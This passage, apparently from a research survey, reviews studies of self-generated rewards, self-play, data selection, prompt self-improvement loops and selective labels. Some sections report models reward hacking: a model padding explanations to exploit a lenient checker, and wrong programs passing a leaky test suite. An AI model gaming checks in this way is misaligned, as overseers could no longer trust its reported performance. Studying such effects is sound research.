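Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a reason why wrong labels can do so little damage. Each update combines contributions from many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The error from a wrong label is the difference between its contribution and the one a correct label would have made. If these errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the useful contributions share a direction and add up.

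Let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update that correct labels would give. If individual errors are about as large as individual useful contributions, their formula becomes

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with wrong labels, ρₑ is the average alignment between pairs of errors, and ρ_g is the average alignment between pairs of useful contributions.

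Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, roughly what they measured for one model. The size of R then depends on whether the errors are aligned:

| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as aligned as the useful contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but not shared ones. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on the length of the solution, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the expected update pointed slightly the wrong way.

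Labels from real majority votes behaved like the random flips. In five models, before any training, the expected update from majority-vote labels had the same direction as the update from correct labels, within measurement error. In the main model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Correct labels still worked better than majority-vote labels in a longer run. After 20 updates, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a single answer on 500 test problems by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for correct labels. It raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more often, as expected from sharpening.

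### Where these findings agree and where they clash

Wrong votes do little harm until their errors share a direction, which could explain why the early gains give way to collapse. A model's first mistakes are mostly specific to particular questions, but if one answer starts to win votes on many questions, every vote for it pushes the model in the same direction. No one has yet measured how aligned the errors are over the course of a full collapse. Wilson and colleagues stopped at 20 updates and found that errors from successive updates were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

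*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong votes cause the later collapse. The researchers trained three models on majority votes and saw the accuracy of the votes fall before the models' performance did. Training stayed stable when they used the correct answers to leave out every question with a wrong vote. Correcting a limited number of randomly chosen wrong votes did not prevent collapse. Correcting the votes that most distorted the rewards worked best.

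Wilson and colleagues expect problems when a learner revisits the same questions until errors on them build up. But He and colleagues' 32-question runs did not collapse, even though each question came up 600 times. A likely reason is that unanimous votes produce no further updates, so the errors stop accumulating. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's votes are still split.

The two groups that tested fixed labels reached different conclusions. Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes from the original model as labels and never revised them. Training became more stable, and the model performed about as well as with updated votes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the useful update. The studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear which result would hold more widely.

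Taking more samples makes a majority vote more reliable only if the model's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error: the most likely answer may be wrong, or a finite sample may fail to pick it out. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a vote of nine samples is right 27% of the time and a vote of 65 about 5%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same votes are right 73% and 95% of the time. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of sampled solutions from 8 to 64 left average accuracy at about 34.4%.

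Whether self-generated rewards work also depends on the original model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that they worked for Qwen models in mathematics and science, where the models' earlier training was strong, but not for Llama models. When trained on eight mathematical questions with correct answers, a Llama model learned them faster than a Qwen model but improved less on a separate test. The Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates, by which point its test accuracy had risen by 11 percentage points. The Qwen model took 170 updates, and its test accuracy had risen by 32 percentage points.

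Rahman and colleagues link the difference to whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer. Training a Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning let it improve with self-generated rewards, and more mathematical text strengthened the effect. This suggests that the model family is not the obstacle.

### A proposer and a solver

In self-play systems such as *Absolute Zero*, a proposer writes each task and a solver attempts it. The two are often the same model with different instructions.

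*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to study what keeps this kind of training stable. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. Running the program gives the true output.

The solver can be rewarded in two ways. In the first, an answer earns 1 if it matches the true output and 0 otherwise. The second rewards agreement. The solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it. Unlike the all-or-nothing vote, the second reward gives minority answers some credit, but it is still highest when all the answers are the same.

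The proposer earns more when the solver fails:

$$\text{proposer reward}=1-\text{solver's success rate}$$

It estimates the solver's success rate from eight attempts. In one version, an attempt succeeds if it matches the true output, and in the other, if it matches the output the proposer claimed its program would give. Under this formula, a task the solver can never get right earns the proposer the most reward, so the proposer has a reason to write unpredictable programs, much like the agent in front of a noisy TV.

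The data gate runs each program twice and admits the task only if both runs finish and print the same output. It does not check the solver's answers. When the gate is off, any task the system can parse enters the training pool.

#### Seven configurations

Pu and colleagues tested seven combinations on this coding task and on a toy language described below:

| Proposer graded on | Solver graded on | Data gate | Coding accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
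|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claimed output | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

All four combinations learned the coding task when the gate was on, including the one in which neither role's reward used the true output. When the gate was off, all four fell below 1% accuracy, far worse than the untrained model, and also lost accuracy on two other kinds of programming problem.

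The solvers rewarded for agreement failed in the same way as the majority-vote models. Pu and colleagues subtracted the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, this gap rose to about 1.0, the largest optimism possible, within roughly 200 updates, which means the answers agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong.

The solvers graded on truth failed for another reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. The reward correctly measured whether a solver matched the recorded output, but such a program may print something different each time, so matching was partly luck and there was no stable answer to learn.

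#### The toy language

To check this explanation, Pu and colleagues built a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer, so the proposer cannot write an ambiguous task. Solvers graded against the true answers no longer collapsed without the gate, scoring 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53. Solvers rewarded for agreement still scored well below the untrained model.

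The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance. The gated runs' gains, from 0.53 to 0.60–0.63, are much less certain.

So a solver graded on truth needs answerable tasks, whether a gate or the language itself provides them. The evidence is harder to interpret for solvers rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues argue that a strict gate is enough to keep these solvers stable, and it was in every run they tried. But training with agreement rewards eventually collapsed on DAPO's mathematical questions, which also have definite answers, so well-posed tasks don't guarantee stability in general.

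The runs lasted at most 700 updates, which may be too short to show a slower collapse. The gated pool also nearly stopped growing. In the run where neither reward used the truth, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool late in training. The pool may have acted like one of the small question sets that did not collapse, but nobody has tested this.

#### Letting some rejected tasks through

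Pu and colleagues also weakened the gate gradually by admitting a random share of the tasks it would have rejected. In this experiment, they graded the proposer on its own claims and rewarded the solver for agreement.

With a 5% leak from the start, accuracy on the coding test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but only 0.004 at 40%. The gap on the training tasks was therefore an early warning sign, visible at a leak rate that hardly affected test accuracy.

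The problem showed up even later on a broader test that mixed the coding task with other, partly easier problems. At a 40% leak, the model's average score on this test was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, despite near-total failure on the task it was training for.

The same 5% leak gave a worse result in a second experiment, where the gate was strict for the first 150 updates and leaked afterwards. Accuracy followed the strict run until update 400, then fell to 0.481 at update 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. It is odd that the leak did more harm when it started later, but there is only one result for each setting, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference. Neither experiment suggests that a small leak helps by enlarging the pool, because the strict gate gave the highest accuracy in both.

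#### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement rather than correctness collapsed faster when the proposer was graded on the truth than when the proposer was graded on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that access to the truth leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, which the solver can easily answer consistently, so it reaches complete agreement sooner.

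The faster collapse was observed, but the reason for it is still a conjecture. Elsewhere, Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which seems to imply that the less informed proposer would cause the faster collapse. The toy language results don't clearly support the paradox either, since the solver paired with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other solver at 0.18. It is safer to conclude that improving one role's reward may not compensate for a bad reward in the other.

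### Rewarding the proposer for useful tasks

To get better tasks, designers have tried alternatives to rewarding the proposer simply for making the solver fail. One simple change, used in *Absolute Zero*, is to give no reward for tasks the solver never solves. R-Zero, one of the systems He and colleagues review, gives the highest reward when the solver is about 50% certain. Both methods discourage impossible tasks, but neither measures whether the solver learns anything useful from a task.

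*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates that directly. It asks how much a small training step on the new task would reduce the solver's error on a set of reference problems. If g is the direction that most increases the solver's error on the new task's solution, and g_ref is the corresponding direction for the reference problems, then a step of size η reduces the reference error by approximately

$$\eta\; g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

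The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref, so the proposer can't earn more just by writing tasks that cause large updates. The reward is a form of learning progress, but the reference problems determine which progress is rewarded. A verifier must still confirm a solution to each task, and the solver must succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The method therefore improves the choice among valid tasks but doesn't test whether a good reward could replace the data gate.

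In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematical problems that the proposer never saw. Compared with *Absolute Zero*'s difficulty reward, *CompassPlay* raised average accuracy over three runs from 56.9% to 58.4% on three coding benchmarks and from 47.7% to 50.4% on five mathematical ones. The coding gain is large relative to the variation between runs, but the mathematical gain is not. Because the reference problems were mathematical, the reward steered the proposer toward mathematics even though the training tasks were all code.

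A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% on mathematics, about the same as training with the difficulty reward. Training the proposer to write hard tasks therefore had not improved the mathematics score.

The second set of experiments was in theorem proving, where a computer checks every proof. The proposer based each new theorem on one that the solver had already proved. The reference direction came from the proof of the original theorem, so the proposer could score well by copying that theorem, and it learned to do so. After 75 rounds, 96% of the tasks eligible for the reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40.

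These copies were valid theorems with correct proofs, so a validity check would not have caught them. The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, equal to 1 minus the share of words that the new theorem and the original have in common. With this factor, the system needed 40% less computing time to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once.

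The two versions differ in whether the proposer has access to the reference its reward is based on. When the original was visible, copying it was the easiest way to score, but the proposer had nothing to copy when the reference problems were hidden. The comparison is not clean, because the subject, the models and the source of the reference also changed.

### Making cases compared with picking them

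Majority voting is similar to picking cases by their outcomes. Training favours those of the model's 32 solutions that are closest to the consensus, just as the learner on pure noise kept the points closest to its line. The data gate is also a selection rule, applied to proposed tasks. In both cases, though, the model produces the pool, so training on one round's selection changes the next round's pool.

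A learner that writes its own labels also has fewer limits than one that selects from measured data. When a learner picks 50 of 100 measured points, it can usually find a half that fits its line better than the full set does, but it cannot move the points, so a wrong line still leaves some residuals that reveal the problem. If it writes the labels, it can put every point on its line and score 1 however poor the line is.

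A learner that makes its own tasks can also write tasks from outside the population it is meant to learn. For example, a program with no stable output may not belong to that population, whereas any subset of a random pool, even an unrepresentative one, consists of cases that really occur. Sugiyama's weights can correct for choosing some inputs too often, but they cannot restore kinds of task that the proposer never writes, or provide an answer to a task that has none.

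Rodemann and Bailie's bound on distortion applies in principle to examples the learner generates itself, but it doesn't usefully limit distortion when a system replaces its whole sample at once.

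## Experiments in which a score decides what is kept

In the self-play experiments, the model wrote the pool it trained on. More often, someone else supplies the pool, and a score determines which training problems, answers or changes to the system to keep. Researchers have tested all three kinds of selection against held-out data.

### Training reward as a guide to choosing problems

A developer who has several sets of training problems but lacks the resources to test each one separately might choose the set with the highest training reward, since that reward is already recorded. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward predicts later accuracy when a language model learns from mathematical problems and a program checks its answers.

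Most of their sets came from DAPO, the large collection on which majority voting had collapsed. They identified 46 attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter more for olympiad-style problems than for simple arithmetic, and ranked problems by how strongly each activates them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on the top, middle and bottom tenths of this ranking, a random tenth, and the full collection. For comparison, they used LIMR, a set of 1,389 problems that other researchers had picked from a different pool of olympiad questions.

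Over all the runs, training reward had a correlation of −0.18 with accuracy on other tests. Over the averages for seven ways of choosing problems, the correlation was 0.03. The table shows four of the seven, with percentage accuracy on tests that range from school problems (GSM8K) to hard competition problems (AIME):

| Training problems | Final training reward | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
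|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 69.1 | 36.8 | 16.5 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 68.6 | 38.4 | 14.9 |
| Full collection | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 67.9 | 36.3 | 17.5 |

LIMR earned the highest training reward and the full collection the lowest. LIMR also gave better results than the full collection on four of the five tests, but worse on AIME. However, the bottom tenth, with about a third of LIMR's reward, beat LIMR on three tests. Training reward measures how often the model solves the problems in its training set, so an easy set can earn a high reward even if the model learns little from it.

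The evidence is weaker than the two correlations suggest. Each run covered only about 1,000 problems, so the runs on a random tenth and those on the full collection both trained on about 1,000 random problems from the same pool. These nearly identical experiments ended with rewards of 0.47 and 0.20, so the recorded reward must be very noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. Seven averages are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. A plain average of the five tests above correlates with reward at about 0.5, or 0.2 without LIMR. Chen and colleagues' results give no good reason to choose data by training reward, but they don't prove that the reward carries no information.

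The advantage of the bottom tenth also depended on the setting. The bottom tenth beat a random tenth by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three tests. When Chen and colleagues repeated the selection within the olympiad pool, no method was clearly better than the others, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model the top tenth did better than the bottom.

### Asking an agent to pick the data

A developer could also let an AI agent choose the training data. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pool of recorded task attempts, a small language model they could run but not train, and four hours on one graphics processor. Each agent picked five separate groups of examples and ranked the groups by how much it expected each to help. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the small model on each group and tested it on tasks the agents had not seen.

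The agents' first choices were only slightly better than random ones. On tool-use tasks, with 50 examples per group, they averaged 0.35 to 1.78 percentage points above a random group's 34.75%. On tasks in a computer terminal, with 1,000 examples per group, they scored between 0.55 points below and 0.99 points above a random group's 11.55. The random groups' scores varied by about a point between evaluations.

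On the terminal tasks, the agents identified the best of the five groups they had picked in 6 of 30 runs, which matches the 20% expected from guessing. On tool use, they identified it in 7 of 18. GPT-6 Astra was right in all three of its tool-use runs but in only one of its three terminal runs. The best terminal group scored 15.16, and the agent that picked it had ranked it fourth of five. Because this was the highest of 150 noisy scores, it probably overstates how good the group is.

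The agents drew opposite conclusions from the same measurements. One rule favoured examples that the small model predicted badly, on the theory that it had more to learn from them. Another favoured examples the model already predicted well, which resembles keeping the points closest to a fitted line.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Earlier arguments for active learning held that a learner can save labels by asking about the most informative cases. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested for this benefit in preference training, where a judge compares two of a model's responses and training makes the preferred one more likely. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses that the model rated furthest apart. They compared this method with choosing pairs at random.

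Active selection did not consistently raise the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. It also made each cycle of choosing, labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative because the current model has just written all the responses. They did not test this explanation separately.

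The win rate was also a poor guide to general ability. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Active selection sometimes helped preserve accuracy. With one small model and a judge designed for safety, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but did not fall under active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so others may do better, and their models had at most 7 billion parameters.

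### When a faulty test suite does the selecting

A checker that accepts some wrong answers also selects what a model learns from. In the digit experiment, the researchers planted the first hacks themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead used faults already present in a widely used test suite and registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

The suite comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises. In one version, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests. Both versions used the same exercises, random seeds and computing budget, and each ran five times for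 400 updates.

The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests. On 292 exercises kept out of training, the model trained on the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra tests also scored these exercises, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on those tests.

Each model's reward came from its own tests, so the 8.37-point difference in reward mostly shows that the original tests are more lenient, not that the model became better at exploiting them. The held-out result doesn't rule out harm from the faulty tests. The upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as acceptable. But training had raised accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, so a loss of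 0.75 points would be a substantial part of those gains.

#### Selected, not taught

Zhang argues that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of accepted programs that were wrong should have grown. It hardly changed, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors in programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of these errors were at least as common in such programs from untrained models as in those from trained models. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single trick.

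This fits how the training works. The model writes eight programs for each exercise, and each update favours those with above-average reward. A correct program and a wrong one that is accepted earn the same reward, so the update does not directly favour the wrong one. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the accepted share p rises while the hacked share q stays flat, so correct answers still become more common. There was some pressure toward errors, though, because in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong.

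The errors were also predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On exercises where this check found any, 45.9% of the programs that later earned a reward failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises. About half of all these failures were real bugs. The others had causes such as faults in the extra tests.

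The claim that errors were "selected, not taught" has less support than the held-out result because it comes from analyses that Zhang classes as exploratory. A preregistered follow-up trained two other small models for 800 updates and found no increase in measured exploitation, but for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four points. The follow-up used the same 250 exercises, and none of the experiments covers larger models or longer programs.

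#### A checker that did teach an exploit

Training on a lenient checker can also increase the behaviour that the checker overlooks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a computer policy had allowed or blocked an action. Each policy depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can check every combination of features to work out exactly which ones were responsible for a decision.

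The faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision and did not penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true score on held-out questions fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact score as the reward, the true score rose to 0.871. In all ten replication runs the faulty checker did some damage compared with exact scoring, clearly so in seven, but the amount varied.

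This result probably differs from Zhang's partly because padding an explanation with more features works on almost every question. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests is of little use on the next exercise, whereas one update can strengthen the habit of padding across questions. Padding can also receive a higher reward than a precise explanation that leaves out a necessary feature.

The damage a checker does can't be predicted from how often it prefers the worse answer alone. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a checker that checked only whether the model named the right decision. It could not tell good explanations from bad ones, but the true score fell only slightly, to 0.714. The model named the right decision almost every time, so in 137 of 150 steps every attempt earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

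### Keeping the change that scores best

Some systems improve without training, by proposing changes to themselves and keeping those that score well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four mistakes, and writes up to four new versions. A program scores each version on a small set of questions, which stays the same in every round. Under this *greedy* acceptance rule, the loop adopts the best version if it beats the current one. A holdout of 600 other questions measures real accuracy.

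The loop here selects an instruction. The model's weights never change, and the scoring questions are a random sample. The closest earlier example is therefore the learner that keeps the best of many candidates, not the one that picks its own cases.

#### The noise model

Hu and Tang split the error in a measured gain into two parts. One part is specific to each new version. The other is common to all the versions in a round, because they compete against the same current instruction on the same questions. The best version's gain is then too high by an average of

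$$(1-h)\,\sigma_w\,m_K+E[c]$$

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, excluding the common error, and h is the share of the variance σ_w² that reflects real differences. As before, m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four versions. The first term is the winner's curse from the single-round case. The second is the average common error, which is zero if every round uses fresh questions but may not be if the questions stay the same.

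Suppose the real differences between versions have a standard deviation of 7 points, as in several of Hu and Tang's settings, and the specific error has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which is plausible for 16 questions. Then σ_w is about 9 and h is about 0.61, so the first term is 3.6 points. With 256 questions, the specific error falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.3.

The loop makes this worse by discarding the versions that look bad. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. If a version is really 5 points worse than the current instruction and the measurement error is 5 points, it will appear better about one time in six. When it does, its measured advantage will be 7.6 points too high on average.

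#### What happened over whole runs

In their preregistered experiment, Hu and Tang ran eight loops for each setting and number of questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). All figures are in percentage points:

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Optimism, 16 questions | Optimism, 256 questions |
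|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. More questions also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks.

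The noise model predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. It was much less accurate for individual settings such as Banking77, where it predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9.

The problem also occurs with competent starting instructions. When a newer model began with a competent instruction and 16 questions, the first four loops reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, produced a similar gap. With 16 validation questions, it reported a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real gain was 1.2.

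#### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second chose the best version on half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how often changes help, and set the threshold accordingly.

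None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy in held-out accuracy and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither average difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. It accepted only one change in eight runs with the larger model.

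Greedy acceptance may do relatively well because a lucky score raises the score that later versions must beat. If the current instruction scored 10 points too high, a new version without the same luck has to be more than 10 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It could also block real improvements. With 16 questions, scores overstated the gains from later changes by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points implied by the fresh-question model. This fits lock-in, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

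### Reporting the gain

Since stricter acceptance did not solve the problem, Hu and Tang recommend measuring the result separately. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-question loop uses on its candidates. The separate test removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 questions are enough to correct the bias but not to measure one loop's gain precisely. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points requires a few hundred questions.

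In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the *harness* around an agent, meaning its prompts, tools and controlling code. They ran each candidate harness four times on 48 travel-planning tasks, and after adopting one they measured it again before the next round. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the score rose by 0.143 on those tasks and by 0.133 on 72 held-out tasks. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it rose by 0.056 on the original tasks and by 0.119 on the held-out tasks.

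The agent behaves differently on each run, and the second measurement removes the luck this introduces. It does not remove any fit to the 48 tasks, because the loop reuses them. Only the held-out tasks can test for that fit, and here they show that a loop guided by its own score can make real progress. Tian and colleagues had large improvements to find, at most 26 candidates in the longer loop, and far more data per decision than a 16-question loop.

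If a learner chooses its own training examples by trying many training sets and keeping the one whose model scores best on a small test, the winner's curse applies just as it does to instructions, although its size will depend on how similar the candidates are. Moving from 16 test questions to 256 helped because the questions were drawn at random. If the learner also picks the test cases, adding more may not help, just as a very large pool did not protect the learner that kept the points closest to a line.

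### When reusing the data understates a gain

A closer match to lock-in is the earlier case of a team that picks a model for its test score, updates it, and measures the gain on the same test. Suppose the original model's true accuracy is 70% but it scored 78% by luck, and the updated model's true accuracy is 73%. If the updated model keeps 3 of the 8 points of luck, it scores 76%, so the test shows a loss of 2 points even though true accuracy rose by 3.

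*When the Winner's Curse Protects* shows that the usual advice, to discard the old test and score both models on fresh questions, can waste information. The original model's answers to the old questions are already recorded, so comparing the models on an old question takes one new evaluation, while a fresh question takes two. With 256 old questions and a budget of 256 evaluations, the team gets 256 comparisons by reusing the old questions and 128 by using fresh ones.

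The paper proves that a standard test on the reused questions, which counts how many answers the update fixes and how many it breaks, will pass a worthless or harmful update at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the candidate models tend to fail on the same questions. The proof assumes that the questions were drawn at random, that the team chose the original model by its score on them, and that the team settled on the update recipe before seeing those scores. The guarantee can fail if the team uses the same questions to choose among several updates.

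Experiments on 112 groups of models included both helpful and harmful updates. Using a test that combined reused and fresh questions to decide whether to update led to better accuracy than always or never updating. The experiments did not show that this test beats one that uses the same resources on fresh questions alone. Reusing questions provides more comparisons, but the original model's luck on those questions also makes a real improvement harder to detect.

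Hu and Tang's loops do not meet the conditions, because their new versions compete on the reused questions and the luckiest has an advantage. Their starting instruction also had not won any earlier selection, so selection had not inflated its score. In such a loop, the measured gain from a later step may therefore be too low while the measured gain over the whole loop is still too high.

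## Deployed systems that see only what they chose to look at

Hu and Tang could check their loops against 600 held-out questions because they knew the answer to every one. A lender has no such holdout, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Scoring a lender on the loans it made

This is the *selective labels* problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues defined in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes their definition, in which the outcomes in the data are "a consequence of the existing choices" of human decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' main example was bail, where a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released.

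Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. A model predicts that 500 will repay, and the lender approves those 500 and refuses the rest.

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Refused | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 775 | 225 | 67.5% |

The lender can fill in only the first row, so it measures an accuracy of 95%. Over all applicants, the model is right 67.5% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone will repay (77.5%). If the lender approves only the safest 200 applicants, of whom 196 repay, its measured accuracy rises to 98%, but accuracy over all applicants falls to about 42% because the model now wrongly predicts default for 579 people.

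The 95% is the right figure for judging how the existing loans are doing, but it doesn't show whether the refusals were correct.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on these records learns the chance of an outcome among people a decision-maker selected, which may differ from the chance among everyone with the same file. The two are equal if approval depended only on the file. But suppose loan officers approved applicants with weak files only after an impressive interview, and nobody recorded the interviews. Those applicants will have repaid well, so the model will overrate applicants with weak files in general. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tries to correct for this by using differences between officers, since an applicant one officer would refuse may resemble someone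 another approved.

Retraining can also lock in a bad rule, even if the applicants never change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. Ten percent have x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model's score is θx, where θ ranges from 0 to some maximum, and the lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0.

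If θ is 0, the lender approves everyone, and retraining on all of them leaves θ at 0. If θ starts slightly above 0, the lender approves only the people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. With a maximum of 5, the model gives the approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance. It fits the repayment records of approved applicants almost perfectly but is wrong about the other 90% of the population. As in the pool with two crossing lines, the starting point determines where the loop settles. This model is unusually rigid because it cannot rate both groups highly. The example therefore shows that retraining can go this wrong, but not that it usually does.

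### Patrols and the records they produce

*Predictive policing* uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police learn of some crimes from the public but discover others only because an officer was there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to represent the crimes that officers discover.

The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for region A and black for region B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the region of that colour, and put the ball back. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the region's true crime rate, and if so, the police add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the region without an officer add no balls.

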